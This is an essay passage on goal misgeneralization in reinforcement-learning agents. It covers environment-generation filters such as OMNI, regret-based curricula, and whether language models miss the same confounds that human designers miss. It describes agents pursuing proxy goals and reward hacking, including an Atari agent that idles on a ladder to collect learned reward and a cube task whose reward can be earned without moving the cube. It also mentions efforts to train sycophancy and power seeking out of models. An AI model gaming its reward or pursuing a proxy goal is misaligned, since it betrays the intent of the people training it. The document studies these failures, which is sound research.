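Suppose OMNI's list contained both versions of CoinRun and the agent was making equal learning progress on them. If the language model labelled the version with the moved coin boring, the agent would train on it once for every thousand ordinary levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the share of moved-coin levels that helped was one in fifty. Learning progress would not necessarily lead OMNI to choose the moved-coin version more often either. In the CoinRun replication, the agent collected the moved coin in about 59% of levels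 without pursuing it, and learning progress would be zero as long as that figure stayed the same.

OMNI-EPIC's own tasks include similar cases. In one, a robot has to search a building with eight rooms for a person and guide them to the entrance. The person is always in the same room ("Its location is fixed for now," in the task description), so a robot could memorize the route and complete the task without searching. Moving the person to another room would show whether the robot had memorized the route or learned to search, but the building and the goal would be the same.

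Near copies can still get through the filter because GPT-4o is told to call a task interesting if it meets any one of five criteria, which include novelty, being fun to watch and usefulness to people. In the run with 16 successes, it rejected only one task. But the same preference for novelty also guides the model that writes the tasks, so many near copies may never be written. Faldor and colleagues highlight larger variations, in which three tasks about fetching an object take place outdoors, in connected rooms and on two levels joined by a ramp.

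Later work also emphasises events over positions. *SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model's judgements of interestingness to guide an agent's exploration. Because these judgements are noisy, the paper also tests hand-written rules for a simulated robot at a desk. Under these rules, a state is interesting if, for example, an object is moving, a drawer is open or the robot's hand is close to a block, but the block's position on the desk does not matter.

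Keeping the moved coin would not be enough to break the link between the coin and the right-hand end in OMNI-EPIC. A single agent must encounter the coin both there and elsewhere, but OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task. A new agent starts as a copy of an earlier one, but no agent has to handle the whole archive, and Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence of generalization across tasks. OMNI and DiCode do train a single agent on many tasks.

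### Varying the position inside a task

The filter applies to whole tasks, so it doesn't affect what varies within a task. BabyAI places its objects at random in every episode, and OMNI treats going to a blue ball and going to a red key as the same task. The language model is therefore never used to rate whether a new position is boring. In the kitchen, however, every object is always in the same place, so an agent that learns to pick up the knife may only have learned where to go.

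Environments written as code can place objects at random in each episode, as BabyAI does. In one of OMNI-EPIC's tasks, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone, and the program randomizes the positions of both. But the instructions to the task writer don't call for random placement, and if anything they encourage fixed positions, because the task writer is told to be specific about where objects are relative to the robot.

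### Asking for tasks that separate two explanations

Since the criterion is only a prompt, a designer could reword it to ask for tasks on which two explanations of the agent's behaviour predict different results, rather than for novel tasks. Under that prompt, a CoinRun level with the coin moved would count as more interesting than one with another set of obstacles.

The prompts that Zhang's and Faldor's teams published contain no such request. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a test when they added synonyms to the Crafter tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 classified the synonyms as boring. But the agent received its instructions as unrelated words, so it could not tell that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing. GPT-3 had attributed to the agent a generalization that a person would make. A judge would make the same mistake with the moved coin.

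The team then added a note to the prompt saying that the agent had no prior knowledge of language and perceived synonyms as completely different tasks. The table shows how many of the 630 interesting and boring tasks the agents learned.

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Learning progress | 302 |
| OMNI, original prompt | 307 |
| OMNI, reworded prompt | 393 |
| The researchers' own classification | 389 |

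One note removed the whole disadvantage, so a language model's idea of what is interesting can change with what it is told about the agent. But the researchers already had a better classification to compare with and knew which assumption was wrong. A CoinRun designer who could write the corresponding note ("the agent may be running to the right-hand end") would already have found the confound. A designer without that knowledge would also need the language model to supply the rival explanations, which means listing likely confounds.

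The agent's results could provide some of the missing knowledge. In a preliminary trial, GPT-3 and GPT-4 identified differences in the agent's success rates between synonyms, offered a plausible explanation and changed their classifications. OMNI already tests the agent on every task in its list, including the boring ones, so a program could look for tasks that the language model classifies as copies of a mastered task but on which the agent does much worse. If an agent succeeds in nearly all the original CoinRun levels but far fewer of those with a moved coin, the second task is not a copy for that agent. This check needs no rival explanation in advance, but it can find only variations already on the list.

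OMNI-EPIC discards a task before any agent has tried it, so it would first have to run an existing agent in the new environment. The same applies to methods that use the filter when writing tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one language model writes tasks to find out what another can do, and discards those that aren't "interestingly new" compared with their nearest neighbours. This suits a broad survey of abilities. To find out why a model succeeds, however, we need pairs of tasks that differ in only one factor, and the filter tends to remove the second task of each pair because it is so similar to the first.

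A low score on a near copy can also mean that the copy is faulty. OMNI-EPIC produced a second version of the cube task that differs mainly in starting the robot at a random place instead of a fixed one. In this version's code, the reward meant for moving the cube towards the target depends on the robot's distance from the target, so the robot can earn it by driving there without the cube. An agent that did this would seem to have learned a proxy goal, even though it was following the reward it received.

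## Do varied environments teach the intended goal?

A training environment can correct an agent's goal only if the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different actions there. In CoinRun, moving the coin creates this difference, but adding obstacles does not. Teams that generate environments mostly report returns or success rates, which can rise without any change in the agent's goal.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

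Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the condition exactly. Write V(π; θ) for the average return of policy π in level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π; θ).

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible intended return.

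"At least one" allows for luck. Suppose a mouse in a maze has learned to run to the top-left corner instead of to the cheese. If two routes to the corner are equally short and the cheese lies on one of them, a mouse that happens to take that route eats the cheese anyway, so training on that level doesn't correct the mistake.

Distinguishing levels must also be frequent enough in training, or a policy that always pursues the proxy goal can count as successfully trained. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment, this policy's return there is more than βC below the best possible.

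Timing may matter too. Brown and Young trained maze agents to find one object and then another. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than when the objects shared nothing. Similarly, an agent that has already learned to head right may learn little about coins from later levels where the coin is usually on the right.

### Choosing levels by regret

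In *unsupervised environment design* (UED), a program called the teacher chooses levels while the agent trains on them. Domain randomization is the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value. Many other UED methods look for levels with high regret, where the agent's return is far below the best possible. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, regret is low in easy levels, where the agent does well, and in unsolvable ones, where no policy could do better. It is highest in solvable levels that the agent fails.

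Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy often have high regret. If cheese is worth 1, a corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it is elsewhere. A teacher that maximizes regret should therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it, even if the designer hasn't identified corners as the problem.

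Abdel Sadek's team prove a theorem to this effect. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. The trained policy's regret is then at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels. This bound does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original training mix.

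The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The levels the agent will meet in use belong to the space the teacher searches.
- The agent can train in the distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct there.
- The teacher finds the levels with the highest regret. If it falls somewhat short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The agent sees the whole level. If it doesn't, the bound has to allow for the regret that no single policy can avoid.

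The assumption about the teacher is the hardest to meet in practice. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that exact regret generally can't be computed, because that requires the optimal policy for every level. It also notes that the standard form of UED isn't guaranteed to converge.

### The grid-world experiments

The team tested the idea in three mazes:

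- In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In the third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

The share of distinguishing levels in the training mix ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. The experiments compared domain randomization with two UED methods. PLR⊥ samples levels from the mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains only on these. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, the edits could move a wall or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

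Each UED method used two estimates of regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return from the best return it has achieved in the level. The other uses an algorithm that solves each maze exactly, which would rarely be possible outside a toy problem.

Domain randomization produced proxy-seeking agents until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. These agents still did well in ordinary levels and earned high proxy reward in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. In the corner maze, both UED methods worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, and some versions worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero.

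The UED runs took about twice as long because the program had to score levels as well as train on them. Extra training doesn't explain the difference in performance, since in the dish maze, domain randomization still did worse at low shares after 1.5 billion steps than most UED methods did after 200 million.

In another experiment, the cheese in distinguishing levels was always within a small region around the corner. Regret-based training sometimes taught the mouse to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while domain randomization failed regardless of the region's size. The distinguishing levels therefore do not need to cover every case the agent will meet.

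### Where regret failed

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the key maze when it used the practical estimate of how much better the mouse could do, which depends on the mouse's best past return. A mouse busy collecting keys rarely does well in a level with few chests, so its best past return there is low, and the estimate is too low as a result.

As distinguishing levels became rarer, every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually failed because the teacher had too few of them to find and repeat. Even after successful training, some mice had blind spots when the team tested them individually with the cheese in 122 different positions.

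When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner and failed if they could not. But people had written the edit that moves the cheese, so they had already identified the cheese's position as the factor to vary.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret failed completely. In the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the teacher kept, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

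### Adding a language model

A UED teacher can search only the space that someone has defined. Researchers can enlarge this space without a language model. For example, *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varied the instruction as well as the level, using a formal language in which a program can check each step. Most random pairs of instruction and level were impossible, such as an order to open a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while regret-based training worked much better. Varying the instruction separately from the level should also make the level's layout a poor guide to the goal, but the paper measured success rates, not which goals the agents learned. People still wrote the lists of objects, colours and commands.

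A language model that writes code can add what such lists omit, but an ordinary request for varied or interesting levels does not favour levels that separate two goals. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) similarly criticises language models used as teachers for relying on heuristic prompting instead of deliberately targeting an agent's weaknesses.

To combine the two approaches, a language model could write levels, a program could estimate the agent's regret in each, and the language model could then write variations on the levels with the highest regret. The language model would thus supply the edit that moves the cheese, which Abdel Sadek's team had to write by hand.

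DiCode comes closest. Mitsides and colleagues describe it as a UED method, but it chooses levels by learnability, p(1 − p), instead of regret. They cite evidence that common regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability and that choosing by learnability often works better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats the two measures as serving the same purpose, which is reasonable for finding levels of suitable difficulty. But the two measures can favor different levels when the purpose is to correct a goal. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the corner-seeking mouse, with cheese worth 1.

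| Level | Success rate | True regret | Practical estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard maze, cheese in the corner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes on the way | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability favours the hard ordinary maze, which improves the mouse's navigation but doesn't change its goal. Regret favours the levels with the cheese elsewhere, but the practical estimate of regret can identify them only if the mouse has reached the cheese at least once. DiCode's rule for choosing parent levels would make this problem worse, because it excludes levels the agent usually fails.

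*COvolve* (2026) is more directly adversarial because it has language models write policies and environments that compete in a zero-sum game. But no published study seems to have measured goal misgeneralization in agents trained on environments that a language model proposed, with or without regret-based selection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that nobody has studied selection by learnability in this context. The case for the combination therefore rests on the theorem and the experiment with hand-written edits.

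### Is it only the easy start?

Gains credited to adaptive teachers may come from the easy levels that some of these methods begin with, which might help even without later adaptation. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested this on five simulated four-legged robots, comparing 14 ways of choosing terrain across 350 training runs. Eight numbers, including slope and step height, describe each terrain, and a difficulty setting shrinks all the features towards flat ground.

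The controls were two kinds of domain randomization that didn't use the robot's results. One used only easy terrain, at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other drew the difficulty at random. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the robots. The random terrain was at a quarter of full difficulty, and the new terrain was structured courses, such as staircases and trenches, that no method trained on.

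| Method | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy terrain only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| PLR⊥ | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| PLR⊥ with learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Promotion after success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

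On random terrain, easy levels alone did at least as well as ACCEL, which also starts with easy levels. If ACCEL had been compared only with ordinary domain randomization, its gain would have been wrongly attributed to adaptive selection. The results were different on new terrain, especially for Barkour, where the easy start produced 6 of ACCEL's 16 points of improvement and PLR⊥ with learnability did best without an easy start. Adaptive selection does seem to help with transfer, but the best method varied from robot to robot. The method that did well most often was a simple rule from robotics practice that moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds.

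This benchmark measures whether a robot walks far enough without falling. The terrain never puts two goals in conflict, so the results are not direct evidence about proxy goals. But they do show why studies of goals need the same kind of control. Abdel Sadek's main comparison largely avoids the problem because every method drew its levels from the same mix, and none had a special supply of easy ones.

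An easy start could even harm goal learning. In CoinRun, shrinking every factor towards its default value would put the coin back near the right-hand end just as the agent was forming its goal. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reasonable worry because Brown and Young found that early goals persist.

### When the new levels reward the wrong thing

In the cases so far, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is an imperfect proxy for what they want. New environments can turn the first problem into the second, because a reward that was adequate in the old levels may be wrong in the new ones.

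*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot without thinking of lava. In the environments she considered, her reward produces the same behaviour as one that penalizes lava. If a language model adds lava to the training levels but doesn't change the reward, the robot will learn to drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

A learned reward can fail in a similar way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward model rewarded the agent for being about to get the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Training on more levels with the same reward model could teach the agent to wait beside every key.

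Choosing levels by regret can make such errors worse, because the program calculates regret from whatever reward it has. Suppose a language model writes CoinRun levels with the coin moved, but a share w of them pay the agent for reaching the right-hand end. Each level ends when the agent reaches either place, and the agent can't tell which rule applies. If it goes for the coin with probability q, its average return is

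(1 − w)q + w(1 − q).

As long as w is below one half, this is highest at q = 1, so domain randomization would still favour the coin. But the agent's regret is 1 − q in the correct levels and q in the faulty ones, so its worst-case regret is lowest at q = ½, however rare the faulty levels are. With a perfect teacher, a single faulty level could leave the agent going for the coin only half the time. Training would then be stuck. As *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes, once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the teacher offers only levels where regret cannot fall further.

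A method that can find one useful level among thousands can thus also find a faulty one. Faults may not be rare in environments written by language models, as the bugs in Agent World Model suggest. The rewards of high-regret levels therefore most need checking before the agent trains on them. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests treating the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted, strong in the environments the designer had in mind and weak elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly propose, as future work, training that treats the intended goal as uncertain in rare, distinguishing levels.

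## Do language models miss the same factors as human designers?

Using a language model to write level edits, such as moving the cheese, would widen the search only if the model proposed edits that the designers would have missed.

### Two views of what a model can add

Language models may catch factors that human designers miss, because they learn from text about far more fields than any design team knows. An engineer building a classifier for chest X-rays may not know that hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, so signs of the machine in an image are a clue to illness. Plenty of medical writing mentions this, so a language model could plausibly suggest it as a factor. A model also doesn't get tired or bored, which helps with long lists of classes like those SpurLens covered.

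Language models may miss the same factors as human designers because they learn from text that people wrote. People write about what they notice and think worth recording, so factors that designers overlook may be rare in the text too. One such factor may be episode length, which led Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent to learn the wrong goal.

Developers then train their models to give answers that people like, which may favour familiar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and training on human feedback reduced the variation further.

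Both views can be right about different factors. The portable X-ray machine is well known in one field and unfamiliar in another, so a model can suggest it to designers in the second. It can't do this for a factor that nobody has written about.

### What shared misses cost

Suppose a designer misses a share p of the factors that matter, and a language model misses a share q. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the designer's misses tell us nothing about the model's, and 1 if the two miss exactly the same factors. The share that both miss is

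P(both miss) = pq + ρ √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)].

The table shows what happens if each misses 20%.

| Correlation between misses | Factors that both miss | Designer's misses that the model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |

If 50 factors matter, the designer misses 10 of them. A model whose misses are independent of the designer's would supply 8 of those 10, but a model whose misses correlate with the designer's at 0.8 would supply fewer than 2.

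A model that misses fewer factors may therefore be no more useful than one that misses more. If a model misses 10% of the factors but its misses correlate with the designer's at 0.5, the two together miss 8%. A model that misses 40% independently of the designer would give the same result.

Proposers' misses can be correlated even if none of them copies another. Suppose three-quarters of the factors are easy, and every proposer misses 5% of them. The rest are hard, and every proposer misses 65%. Each proposer then misses 20% overall, as before. Even if the proposers share nothing except which factors they find hard, their misses correlate at about 0.42. Adding more proposers therefore helps much less than it would if their misses were independent.

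| Number of proposers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if the same factors are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.9% |

### How alike are different models?

Kim's team compared language models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

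More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about 2 points more than other pairs. Accuracy one standard deviation above average was associated with over 5 points more agreement. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

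Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would choose them too. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both give the right answer will also count as sharing an error. This could account for some of the extra agreement among accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasting by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people.

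The measure makes high correlations likely. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because the outcomes were the same for both. This would also apply to people forecasting the same questions, but the human range comes from a different study, so it may not be comparable with the range for models.

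Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, studied open-ended prompts, which are closer to a request for a list of factors. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 openly available models, collected 50 answers per prompt from each, and compared the answers' embeddings. Average cosine similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. For 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more similar than different people's answers were. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models whose answers were often nonsense in languages other than English.

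Models can share mistakes about obscure subjects too. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models, from three American companies and one Chinese company, 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four got the same 172 questions wrong. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but the models also tended to go wrong on the same kinds of question. They mostly erred by saying that a script had a feature it lacked, especially religious use. Fukui suspects that the cause is the text all the models learned from, not the design of any one model.

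None of these numbers measures whether two models leave the same factor off a list, so none can be used directly in the formula for shared misses. The closest evidence is the SpurLens comparison, in which about half of the cues from two other models nearly matched one of GPT-4's.

### Are models as close to people as to each other?

We can't infer from high agreement between models how much the factors a model misses overlap with those a human designer misses. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) measured agreement among models and between models and readers on the same scale. They used 120 web pages on which ordinary readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes. They asked 18 models to rank every sentence on each page by importance, and kept the top fifth.

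Readers and models may both favour short sentences near the top of a page, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected from the position and length of the chosen sentences. A score of 0.1 means readers and models shared an extra tenth of their choices beyond that expected overlap.

| Pair | Agreement beyond position and length |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| A reader and the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.047 |
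| Two models (median of 153 pairs) | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |

No model's agreement with readers was clearly higher than readers' agreement with one another. Four GPT models released after the main analysis had agreement scores with readers between 0.029 and 0.042.

On a typical page of 70 sentences, each reader and each model chose 14. Two readers had about 4 sentences in common, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 9. In the formula for shared misses, these overlaps correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.1 between what the two readers left out and roughly 0.5 between what the two models left out. If naming factors worked the same way, a model would complement a designer about as well as a colleague would, and a second model would add less than the first.

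Two differences in method favour agreement among the models. The models all followed the same instruction, while the readers had none. The models' sets also contained their top choices, while the researchers shortened the readers' long sets of highlights at random. When the researchers shortened the models' sets at random too, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the readers' figure.

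Designers' lists may also overlap more than these readers' highlights did, because two engineers working on the same bird classifier have the same purpose. Readers may want different things from the same page, so one may highlight a recipe's ingredients and another its history.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared experts' and models' answers to the same questions about research on microbes and cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with each expert's about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with one another, and they covered most of the key points that three experts had made between them. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did. The experts' answers were brief, which left less room for overlap.

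A model and a person can show low agreement on which factors matter and still miss many of the same ones. Suppose 100 factors matter and 40 of them never occur to anyone. If a designer and a model each name half of the other 60 at random, about half of the entries on each list will be absent from the other, but both lists will omit the same 40 factors.

Some evidence suggests that language models share human biases. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) gave the same tasks to 35 doctors and psychologists and seven language models, and concludes that the models share the human reductionist bias. Spiro compared the subjects on which human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic before ChatGPT existed with the subjects on which language models were. The correlation was 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that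 the models inherited human biases. But it was calculated from five categories of question, and the correlation for questions settled after ChatGPT's release was −0.28.

### Comparing lists of confounds

Lists of confounds would provide more direct evidence. Epidemiologists make such lists when they study a treatment or exposure without a controlled experiment, because other factors might affect both the exposure and the outcome. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each name three such factors that four published studies had not measured.

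The four models made reasonable suggestions that largely overlapped. For a study of smoking and lung disease, all four named genetic susceptibility and workplace exposure to dust or similar hazards, neither of which the original study had measured. The study's researchers didn't necessarily overlook these factors, because they may have had no data on them. Earlier research had also linked both factors to the disease, so the models recalled known risks, which can still be useful to someone who doesn't know them.

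CivilComments allows a small comparison with a list of identities that people made. The two that Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure missed were "male" and "female", which people are unlikely to forget, so the procedure did not simply miss what people miss. But it keeps only patterns that pass statistical tests, so the language model may have proposed both words and the tests removed them.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

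*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared models' ideas with those of experienced people, although the ideas were for training methods, not factors to vary. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), out of smaller models. Separately, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten, with up to eight hours for each.

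The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. This is weak evidence about who has the wider range of ideas, because the agents tested and revised about 150 methods, while the researchers could not revise theirs.

The agents' methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In both cases, the agents followed the dominant literature.

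The researchers' proposals don't seem to have been more original, judging by a language model's novelty scores.

| Source of the idea | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 39 | 42 |
| Researchers | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' best method when a judge rejected familiar ideas | 64 | 66 |

If these scores are right, models and experts both tend to suggest conventional ideas first, and a simple filter can make the model's suggestions more novel than the experts'. But a language model may judge novelty differently from a specialist. In simulated conversations that none of the agents had optimized for, the unusual method for power seeking did much better than the usual method, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

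Starting the agents from human proposals made no clear difference across 30 runs with proposals and 30 without. Giving five agents five different human starting points didn't help either. The proposals may have contained little that the agents couldn't find in the literature, or the tests may have favored conventional methods. The second possibility matters more when choosing which factors to vary, because an unusual factor can be worth adding even if it doesn't improve scores on any existing test.

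All ten behaviours already had tests, and the agents improved their methods by trying to raise their scores on those tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to raise when a failure is new or too rare to have a test. Agents also have no score to raise for a confound that nobody has identified.

### Asking several models

One remedy is to combine lists from different models. In Davey's study, similarity was 0.857 when one model was asked repeatedly and 0.750 when the model was switched. The figure for a group of people was 0.657, so switching models closed about half of the gap.

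Using models from different companies may add little variety. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, three variants of GPT-5.6 agreed with one another at a median of 0.204, almost the same as the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from different companies. Smaller models may add more variety, since the smallest in that study agreed with each other only about as much as readers did, but they may also make worse suggestions.

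Having one model review another's list of factors is a limited safeguard against omissions. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. A reviewer would similarly approve a list that left out a factor it would have omitted too.

Adding a person may help more than adding another model, but only if that person's ideas stay independent. Designers who read a model's list before writing their own may just agree with it. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if both were approaching the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it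 estimated, so it doesn't rule out an influence. Designers can avoid the problem without extra work by writing their own list before reading the model's.

Another option is to give each copy of a model a different starting point. Anthropic did this with an earlier group of research agents to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. It suggested interpretability tools to one agent and reweighting the training data to another.

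### Remembering earlier proposals

A designer who wants hundreds of proposals has to ask many times, and a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its earlier suggestions. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for a batch of five exam questions 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches.

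Their system, Dynamic Context Evolution, keeps a memory across batches:

1. The language model proposes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each one. A program discards any idea with an estimate of 10% or more.
2. The program compares each remaining idea with all those accepted so far and discards near-duplicates, using the same similarity threshold as Wang and colleagues' filter for environments.
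3. The program writes a new prompt that lists recent ideas to avoid, subjects that are already crowded and categories with few entries. It also adds one of four rotating instructions, such as to reverse an assumption behind the recent ideas.

On a task about sustainable packaging, plain prompting produced 5.6% near-duplicates and the full system produced none. The full system was guaranteed to produce none because it deletes any idea that would count as a near-duplicate. The table shows a more informative measure, the number of distinct groups of ideas that a clustering program found after 200 batches.

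| Method | Groups of ideas |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt (three runs) | 2, 14 and 17 |
| Discarding obvious ideas and near-duplicates | 2 |
| Discarding near-duplicates only | 9 |
| Changing the prompt only | 17 |
| Changing the prompt and discarding near-duplicates | 19 |
| Full system (three runs) | 17, 18 and 18 |

Changing the prompt seems to account for most of the benefit, as expected, since a filter can only remove ideas. But the results are fragile. Most of the partial versions were run only once, and one plain run also reached 17. When the clustering program accepted groups of three ideas instead of five, plain prompting averaged more groups (33) than the full system (20).

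Generating more varied data can also make it less useful for training. Lingo and Chhajer trained small text classifiers on the generated material, using the same number of categories for each method. For exam questions, the classifier scored 83.8% with plain prompting and 12.7% with the full system, largely because the filters had left only 54 training examples instead of 355. For packaging, the classifier did slightly better with the full system (19.3%) than with plain prompting (17.1%).

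Filtering out obvious ideas is especially risky when listing confounds. In Waterbirds, the obvious suggestion is the background, which is the actual confound. A designer should therefore collect the obvious factors before applying such a filter.

The instruction to reverse an assumption looks more promising. For Shah and colleagues' grid world, a first list might contain the positions of the apples and the numbers of monsters and shields, all of which describe what is in the grid. If a designer pointed this out and asked for a factor outside the grid, a model might suggest episode length. Lingo and Chhajer didn't test their system on factors, so this is only a guess.

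### New words for old factors

An image editor would produce a different picture from each of the phrases "a misty lake", "a pond at dawn" and "reeds by a river", but all three are values of one factor, the background, and all show water. A thousand more such phrases would not add the size of the bird or the camera's distance from it to the factors being varied.

Sampling settings mostly change the wording. A higher temperature, for example, makes a model choose less likely words. Davey and colleagues cite earlier work in which 81% of pairs of answers from the same model remained very similar even with settings meant to increase diversity.

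Labels can exaggerate variety as well. In Lingo and Chhajer's packaging experiment, GPT-5-mini assigned its 950 accepted ideas to 707 categories, so almost every category had only one or two ideas and looked neglected. The instruction to fill neglected categories therefore gave little guidance.

Changing what a prompt asks for alters a model's answers more than rephrasing it does. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe paraphrased GPT-5.4's instruction, the model kept 91% of its usual agreement with itself. When they asked which sentences a reader would highlight instead of which were most important, it kept only 39%. Some of that drop may reflect worse choices, because the model's agreement with actual readers also fell. For a list of factors, the equivalent would be to ask how the photographers worked, or what will be different in five years, instead of rewording a request for "possible confounds".

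Similar-sounding proposals are not always the same factor, however. For one of the epidemiological studies, three models suggested diet, but Claude mentioned fish, DeepSeek fruit and vegetables, and Gemini sodium and potassium. A program that merged all three into "diet" could lose important differences, because a study that recorded how much fish people ate would not have measured their salt intake.

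It is more useful to count the variables that the proposals would change. Two proposals that set the same variable, such as the background, are two values of one factor, but two that someone could change independently, such as fish and salt, are separate factors.

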